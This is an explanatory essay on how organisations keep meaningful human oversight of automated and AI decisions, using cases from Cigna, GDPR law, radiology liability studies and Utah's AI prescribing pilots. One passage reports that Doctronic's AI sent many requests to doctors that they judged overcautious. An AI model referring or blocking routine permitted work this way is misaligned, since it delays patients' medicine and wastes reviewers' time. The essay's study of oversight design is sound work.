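Baum and Laux say that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it effectively. Chiodo and colleagues summarise four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues: an overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. In practice, an organisation has to provide competence, independent information, authority, time and protection from pressure.

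The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows what can happen when the people overseeing a system lack competence. Fire alarms in France don't call the fire brigade automatically, so the cathedral's alarm, though not an AI system, depended on people in the same way. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm sent the monitoring office a short message that didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was alone and on his third day in the job. He sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade, and couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call for help.

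Better training would have helped with the building, but the call to the manager suggests that the employee also doubted his authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers explicitly that they may override the system, and training them on cases where it is known to be wrong. These cases give reviewers practice at disagreeing with the system, which they don't get from seeing it succeed.

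Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which hotline calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and software shows them a risk score for each call. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the workers' decisions with corrected scores calculated afterwards. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges the study as an exception to the general pattern.

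The most likely explanation is that the workers had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could notice when the score didn't fit. The Detroit detectives could have looked for evidence besides the match, but arrested the man without it. The Allegheny workers also had a way to disagree with the score, although it took extra effort. The study compared decisions with corrected scores, so it couldn't show whether the children were better off, and the workers didn't catch every error. But it does show that experienced staff can notice a faulty system while doing their normal work, which is more than most laboratory experiments would lead one to expect.

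Time is easier for an organisation to take away, because a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna handled certain claims. Software flagged tests and procedures that didn't match the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted them, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records seen by ProPublica, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor quoted in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's) said it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time.

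The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total, at 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Spending five minutes on each of those 60,000 would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 30 full-time doctors. A denial needed a doctor's signature, so the doctors were gates in Baum and Laux's sense, but at 1.2 seconds per claim they can't have formed a view of any patient's case.

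Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system, PxDx, only matches codes and doesn't use AI, speeds up payment for routine tests, and applies after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Whether code matching counts as AI makes little difference to the doctors' role. The timing matters more, since a patient who gets an unexpected bill is better off than one who can't get treatment. But none of this explains how a doctor could judge medical need in about a second.

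Patients rarely correct such mistakes. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about one in 500, according to PBS. After the report, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a congressional committee, wrote to Cigna with the concern that patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered, ProPublica reported. Patients sued the company in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to decide questions of medical need and to consider the patient's medical history. This is more useful than requiring only a doctor's signature, though the law sets no minimum time.

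Proper checking may also take too much time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that oversight and savings conflict when police use general-purpose AI for analysis. An officer using a narrow tool only has to check whether the result makes sense given what else they know, not how the tool produced it. But properly checking a long analysis written by a general-purpose model means doing the analysis again, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

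In the earlier cost rule, this is a case where c, the cost of a review, is close to the cost of doing the work by hand. The argument is too pessimistic about tasks that are easier to check than to do. For example, an officer can confirm that a quoted statement appears in a file much faster than they could have found it. But the argument is useful for testing a business case. If the projected savings assume that a review takes ten seconds, the organisation hasn't budgeted enough time for a real review.

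### The legal test for a "solely" automated decision

Under European data protection law, some rights depend on whether a human is really involved in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. One exception is when the person has explicitly agreed, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene.

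Taken literally, "solely" lets a company avoid Article 22 by having somebody click a button, and Green warns that it may encourage companies to do so. Regulators have therefore read the word more strictly. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities ask for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant information. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it.

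The UK has since put this idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also allows many more automated decisions than before, provided that people are told about them, can contest them, and can get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. As a result, a reviewer's involvement now often determines which safeguards apply, and less often whether the decision is allowed.

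"Meaningful" oversight still has no measurable definition. Some of the guidance Green examined treats constant agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign. Such agreement is a reasonable cause to investigate but a poor test, since even a perfect reviewer would nearly always agree with a reliable system. A reviewer who rejects one case in ten at random looks more independent, but catches only 10% of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct decisions.

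The EU's Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding the article in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it replied that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract.

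Chiodo and colleagues describe the ruling as being about the lender, whose staff had looked only at the score. Baum and Laux take it to mean that producing the score can be the decision, which is closer to what the court held. The difference affects who has to act. If only the lender were at fault, a better reviewer there would fix the problem. Under the court's reasoning, the agency that produced the score has duties of its own, and it can't avoid them by pointing to a clerk at the lender who nearly always follows the score.

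The same could happen at a bank that freezes accounts based on fraud scores it buys from an outside company. A €60 refund is probably too small to count as a significant effect, so the shop's customers would have to rely on other laws.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Even with enough time and information, a reviewer may hesitate to disagree with an AI if doing so is personally risky. Both an employer's targets and the courts can create this pressure. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who rejected the advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard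 care did not give the doctor similar protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. If an AI had missed it too, about 50% sided with the patient in the brain case and 64% in the cancer case. If the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, the figures were about 73% and 79%.

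A rough calculation shows what this could do to a reviewer. Suppose a radiologist who makes a mistake has a 50% chance of losing in court after agreeing with the AI, and a 73% chance after overruling it. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong, overruling it is the safer choice for the radiologist only when

q × 0.50 > (1 − q) × 0.73

which means that q must be above about 59%. Without the difference in blame, the threshold would be 50%. Between the two, the radiologist would protect themselves by going along with an AI that is probably wrong.

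Patients are much more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary follow-up. A radiologist therefore has a strong legal reason to agree with the AI when it flags a possible cancer, and much less reason to agree when it doesn't. The likely result is more false alarms, which also harm patients but seldom lead to lawsuits.

The participants read short written accounts alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. Every account ended in harm. Nobody sues when a doctor correctly overrules the AI, so those cases don't help the doctor's reputation in court. Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms are false looks promising as a remedy. When participants learned this rate, fewer of them sided against the radiologist who had overruled an alarm, at least in the brain case. Hospitals that keep such figures, and that ask doctors to give a short reason for accepting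 or rejecting the AI's finding, would give a court more evidence than the disagreement alone.

### Dividing oversight between several people

Much of what a reviewer needs is outside the reviewer's control, so other people have to be responsible for it. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Gaube and colleagues developed a way to record who does what. They separate a task layer, where people and the AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in. For each layer, an organisation writes down the task, the technology, the people and the organisational rules. One person can have a role in both, like a radiologist who uses an AI tool and reports its faults.

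The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, for example by retraining the model. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In each part, people monitor the work, assess the risk, decide what to do and, if necessary, intervene. They then monitor the results of the intervention.

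Gaube and colleagues break the cycle down into practical questions. Monitoring works only if the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires an action that is feasible at that moment and someone who is able to take it, which includes having permission, skill and willingness. These questions help locate a failure. At Cigna, the files existed but the doctors didn't open them. At Three Mile Island, the operators looked at a reading that didn't show what they needed to know.

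The seminar group tried the template on four examples, including an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. Software transcribes what applicants say, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates how well they fit the job, from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, so good applicants can get low scores.

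| Oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant themselves |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance over time, including differences between groups | Warn the others or stop the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Warn the others, stop the system or propose a fix |

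When the group wrote down these roles and the thresholds for acting, they found a risk that two of the designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. They don't describe how this would happen, but the hiring manager might, for example, see a low score for an applicant with a strong accent and assume that the technician would have stopped the system if it were unreliable. The technician might see normal averages and assume that the manager will notice any individual mistakes. Both would be doing their jobs as they understand them, and the applicant wouldn't get an interview. Oversight may fail in a similar way in the group's air traffic control example if it is unclear what the controller does and what the supervisor does.

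Adding a second overseer can therefore make both less careful. The completed hiring template doesn't fully solve this. Under it, all the overseers decide for themselves when to intervene, and both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system, but it doesn't specify when either of them must. The hiring manager is also responsible for filling jobs quickly, which is a reason not to reassess applicants by hand. The template makes such conflicts visible, but somebody with authority over all three people still has to resolve them. So far its creators have tested whether it is practical to fill in, but not whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

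Specific duties would close the gap better than a general one. The company could require the technician to stop the scoring whenever the transcription error rate for any group of applicants exceeds a set limit. It could also require the manager to assess every applicant whose recording falls below a set sound quality, and provide enough paid hours to do so. The technician would then be responsible for ignoring the limit, and the company for failing to set one or to pay for the hours.

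## Testing the review and changing it over time

A company can give its reviewers clear duties and paid hours and still not know whether they stop any errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can't tell this from a log of approvals, so it has to compare its reviewers' decisions with answers it knows to be right.

### Four measures of a review

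Suppose the shop takes 1,000 past refund claims, works out the right answer to each, and has an employee review the agent's proposals as if the claims were new. The agent is wrong about 20 of the claims.

| | Employee accepted the proposal | Employee rejected or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was right (980 claims) | 931 | 49 |
| Agent was wrong (20 claims) | 8 | 12 |

The catch rate is 12 out of 20 (60%), and the wrong override rate is 49 out of 980 (5%). These are the rates of the better reviewer in the earlier cost rule.

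The shop should also compare the result with what the agent and the employee would each achieve alone. The agent alone gets 980 claims right. With the employee's review, the shop gets 943 right, assuming that every caught error ends in the correct decision. If employees who never see the agent's proposals get 960 right, the combination does worse than either. The review might still be worthwhile, because the 12 errors it catches could be large payments to fraudsters, while the 49 wrong overrides could cost little to correct. But the shop would miss those overrides if it measured only the catch rate.

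The remaining measure, time per case, is mainly useful for detecting reviews that were too quick to be real. At Cigna the average was 1.2 seconds, too short for anyone to have read the files. A longer time doesn't prove that the employee read the file, because a claim can stay open while they do other work.

In everyday work, the right answers are harder to get. Some errors come to light later, such as when the same photograph of a broken kettle appears in a second claim. Wrongly refused refunds rarely do, because an honest customer may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The shop can have a second employee decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's proposal or the first employee's decision. Both employees can make the same mistake, so the second decision is a good but imperfect standard for judging the first.

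### Rejection rates and agreement rates

Most managers look at the rejection rate, because the software records it anyway. With p for the agent's error rate, d for the catch rate and w for the rate of wrong overrides, as before, it is:

rejection rate = p·d + (1 − p)·w

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how often the agent is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, or how often the reviewer rejects correct proposals. Suppose the logs at two companies both show a 2% rejection rate, and neither reviewer ever rejects a correct proposal. At the first company, the agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches every error. At the second, the agent gets 10% wrong and the reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, so 80 errors in every 1,000 claims get through. A falling rejection rate could likewise mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped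 reading.

Utah has published figures that show how hard it is to interpret doctors' agreement with an AI system. Under an arrangement with the state, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist. When the pilot became public, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

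The second doctors therefore sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases, so many of the first doctors' objections may have been wrong overrides. But the second doctors saw only the cases the first doctors had objected to, so their review could only raise the agreement rate. They would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctors approved.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending renewal. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. These overcautious referrals take up doctors' time and delay patients' medicine.

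These percentages don't measure how often the system is wrong, because doctors disagree with one another and a hurried doctor agrees with nearly everything. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. To tell whether doctors agree because the system is good or because they are rushing, someone would have to include some renewals known to be wrong among those they review.

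### Planted errors

Airports have done this for more than two decades, using a method called *threat image projection*. While a screener watches X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, a knife or a bomb. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real bag without it. The software also notifies screeners when they miss one. Supervisors get a catch rate for each screener, and screeners practice spotting objects they may never see in a real bag.

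The shop could plant false claims in the same way, such as one with a photograph of a different kettle. If the employee approved a planted claim, the software would have to cancel the payment, just as Anthropic made sure in its trial that approving a planted command did no harm.

Suppose the shop plants 50 errors and its employees catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, but 50 is a small number. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

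0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. If the other figures in the cost rule stay the same, review starts to save money once each error costs more than about $540 at the 46% rate, or about $335 at the 74% rate. The shop would need about 370 planted errors to narrow the interval to five points either side.

Comparing employees would require even more errors. If five people share the 50 errors, each gets ten, and someone who catches six of ten could have a true catch rate from 26% to 88%. If a manager ranked staff on these results, the order would mostly be due to chance.

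People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct refunds in a row expects the next one to be correct and stops looking sooner.

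Planting errors to test reviewers makes errors more common. If one refund in 200 is really wrong and the shop plants one error in every 20 claims, the employee sees about 11 errors in 200 claims instead of one. Because the employee sees errors more often, the measured catch rate is probably higher than it would be without the test. The employee may well catch more real errors too, but only while the planting continues. If the shop measures a catch rate of 60% over a month and then stops planting errors, it can't assume the rate will stay at 60%.

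The shop also has to choose which errors to plant. Invented errors reflect what somebody thought might go wrong. Real errors from the shop's records are more lifelike, but the shop only knows about the ones that somebody found, which are presumably easier to find than the rest. Either way, the test may overstate how well employees would catch a new kind of mistake. Employees may also learn to recognise the planted claims, especially if the shop keeps reusing the same photographs.

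An employee who rejected every claim would catch every planted error, so the shop also has to include claims it knows are genuine and count how many the employee refuses. It should tell staff that it plants errors and what it does with the results, but not when it plants them. If it cuts people's pay for every miss, it can expect them to wrongly override the AI more often.

### When people and AI do better together

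Many experiments have compared a person working with AI to the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* MIT Sloan (2024), where they work, calls it the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

Each result is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. This puts experiments with different scoring on one scale, where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. A positive number means the combination did better.

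| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

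On average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows matter most for a reviewer. They show that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but beat both when the person was better.

One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite shows both patterns with the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, a shop should test how well its employees judge claims without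 the agent before it relies on them to correct it.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as accepting or refusing a refund, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that writing a text combines routine parts with parts that need a person's knowledge, so the person and the AI can divide the work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a decision in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support a conclusion.

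Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. That fits the mixed results for explanations in the earlier experiments with radiologists.

The averages cover very different experiments, and nearly all the variation between results comes from real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't use the table to predict its own result. The comparison is also a little too strict, because picking the better of two measured scores afterwards favours whichever was higher by chance. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, not the consequences of errors.

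All the experiments date from before mid-2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so more tasks now probably belong in the last row, where adding a person lowered performance. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for a 2026 model also suggests this.

More recent work supports a different way of combining the two. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The researchers combined separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide whether to overrule an AI. A hospital could copy this by collecting both opinions before either side sees the other's, but it would have to pay for at least one full human diagnosis for every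 case, and usually several.

### Reducing review in stages

If tests show that a review adds little, the organisation can reduce it step by step. Utah is trying this with new prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a visit to a doctor (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, and can choose only from approved creams and gels. Fixed rules called hard stops block or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

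ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, a doctor checks a sample every week.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the pilot starts with a gate and moves to a switch that works afterwards. That is reasonable for acne cream, because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can still call the patient before it does much harm. The same plan would be bad for a drug whose first dose could be dangerous.

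The state's own account, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes tougher conditions for moving between stages. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for the second stage only after doctors and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". Reviews are weekly in the second stage, and in the third, doctors audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Meeting a benchmark is a better reason to reduce review than reaching a number of patients, which only shows how much people have used the system.

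If doctors review 100 cases and find no errors, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. By the same rule, finding no errors in 500 cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. If the service then grew to 10,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions. According to Fortune, John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raised this problem about Doctronic's 99.2% figure, arguing that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale.

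The rule assumes that the doctors catch every error. If they catch 60%, the limits rise to about 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. This is another reason to plant errors, since a clean record proves very little when the reviewer's catch rate is unknown.

The record on hard stops is weaker evidence than the number of applicants suggests, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop show whether the system catches them. If 20 of the first 500 applicants were pregnant or had another reason for exclusion, and the system stopped all 20, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such patients.

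A system below the 95% benchmark can also pass by chance. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, just above the benchmark. In a test of 100 cases, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of scoring 95% or more. Testing several hundred cases would make this much less likely.

Other Utah pilots have stricter requirements. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which a doctor checks beforehand. It then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000, which a doctor checks afterwards, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the 98% requirement.

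Doctronic's pilot exposed a further problem with counting cases. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the original safeguards required doctors to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they took effect and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Doctronic could renew about 190 drugs, so 250 renewals average little more than one per drug. A system could pass by handling common blood pressure pills well and then renew a rarer drug unchecked. The state now requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs before that group can move on. Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, so the state isn't just following a timetable.

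Once the third stage begins, rare errors become very hard to detect. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and doctors check 10% at random. The doctors have about a 10% chance of finding a serious mistake in a given month, even if they catch every one in the prescriptions they check. Utah therefore also has companies report complaints, referrals and hard stops to the state, and has outside auditors test the systems' safeguards.

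These reports still leave out how well the doctors review. They cover agreement between the doctors and the AI, but the state's published list does not include a catch rate. Utah's Medical Licensing Board has also questioned the supervision. In April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which it had learned about only after launch. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

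### Going back a stage

The evidence for allowing less review is about a particular system, used by particular people for a particular purpose. If any of these changes, some of that evidence no longer applies.

A serious incident is the clearest reason to return to full review. In Utah, a company must report a severe harm to a patient, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing by itself, and doctors review every case again. It is wise to make this automatic, because a company that has just had an accident is badly placed to judge whether it was a one-off.

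A new model version is easier to overlook because it may arrive as a routine update. Strictly, the count of error-free cases should restart from zero. But if the provider updates its model every month, a shop that needs 500 checked claims each time may never finish. A practical compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act, and have employees check the claims on which the two disagree. If the versions agree on 97% of 1,000 claims, employees check the other 30. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but the old version's error rate already included those.

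Small adjustments need the same care. After doctors called many of its system's referrals overcautious, a founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after acceptance with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits this by requiring written approval from all parties for any change to the company's plan and safety protocol.

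New users can matter as much as new software. An acne system that did well with its first month of users may do worse with later patients whose skin looks different in photographs. The refund agent may do worse after Christmas, or once fraudsters have worked out what it accepts. A change of reviewers matters too, because the catch rate was measured only for the reviewers who took the test.

Some changes show up only in the results, so the organisation needs a threshold for acting on them. Suppose the shop checks 100 random refunds a week and normally finds two errors. If nothing has changed, it will find five or more in about 5% of weeks, which means two or three false alarms a year. If the error rate has risen to 6%, it will find five or more in about 72% of weeks. Five errors would be a sensible trigger for checking every refund until somebody knows the cause. The shop should set the number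 beforehand, because a bad week is easy to explain away afterwards.

Returning to full review also has to be feasible. If Nolla's service reached 10,000 prescriptions a month and two doctors each spent five minutes on every one, full review would take about 1,700 hours of doctors' time a month. A company that has let its reviewers go can't resume that at short notice and would have to stop prescribing instead.

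### Whether doctors lose their skills

Full review also depends on people who can still judge a case without the AI. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about using AI to build software. They treat an organisation's style of oversight and its ability to keep staff skilled as separate dimensions, and argue that a higher level on a dimension isn't always better. An organisation could reduce its reviews for good reasons and still lose the skills needed to resume them.

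The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) and their co-authors studied how doctors perform without such a tool once they are used to it. At four Polish centres, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with examinations also done without AI in the three months after.

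The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations before the tool was introduced to 22.4% in 648 afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

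A fall of about a fifth is large, and these were experienced doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors.

But the study was observational, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from everything else that changed in those months. Part of the drop may have happened because the clinics were busier, because the later patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or because doctors were unusually careful in the first period, knowing that a study was starting.

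Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the tool to mark something, and kept it when the tool was off. The researchers themselves describe a change in behaviour. A habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would take retraining, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened.

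By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, calls the results of a newer study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. With one worrying study and one reassuring one, it is too early to say that routine use of AI makes doctors less skilled, or for a hospital to assume that its doctors could take over unaided.

A hospital can test this on its own staff by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days throughout the year and comparing detection rates on those days over time. Patients examined without the tool might lose some benefit, so the hospital would need to keep such days few and explain them. The shop can run its test more easily, by giving employees one claim in 20 without the agent's proposal. This shows how well they do alone and keeps them in practice for when the shop has to turn the agent off.
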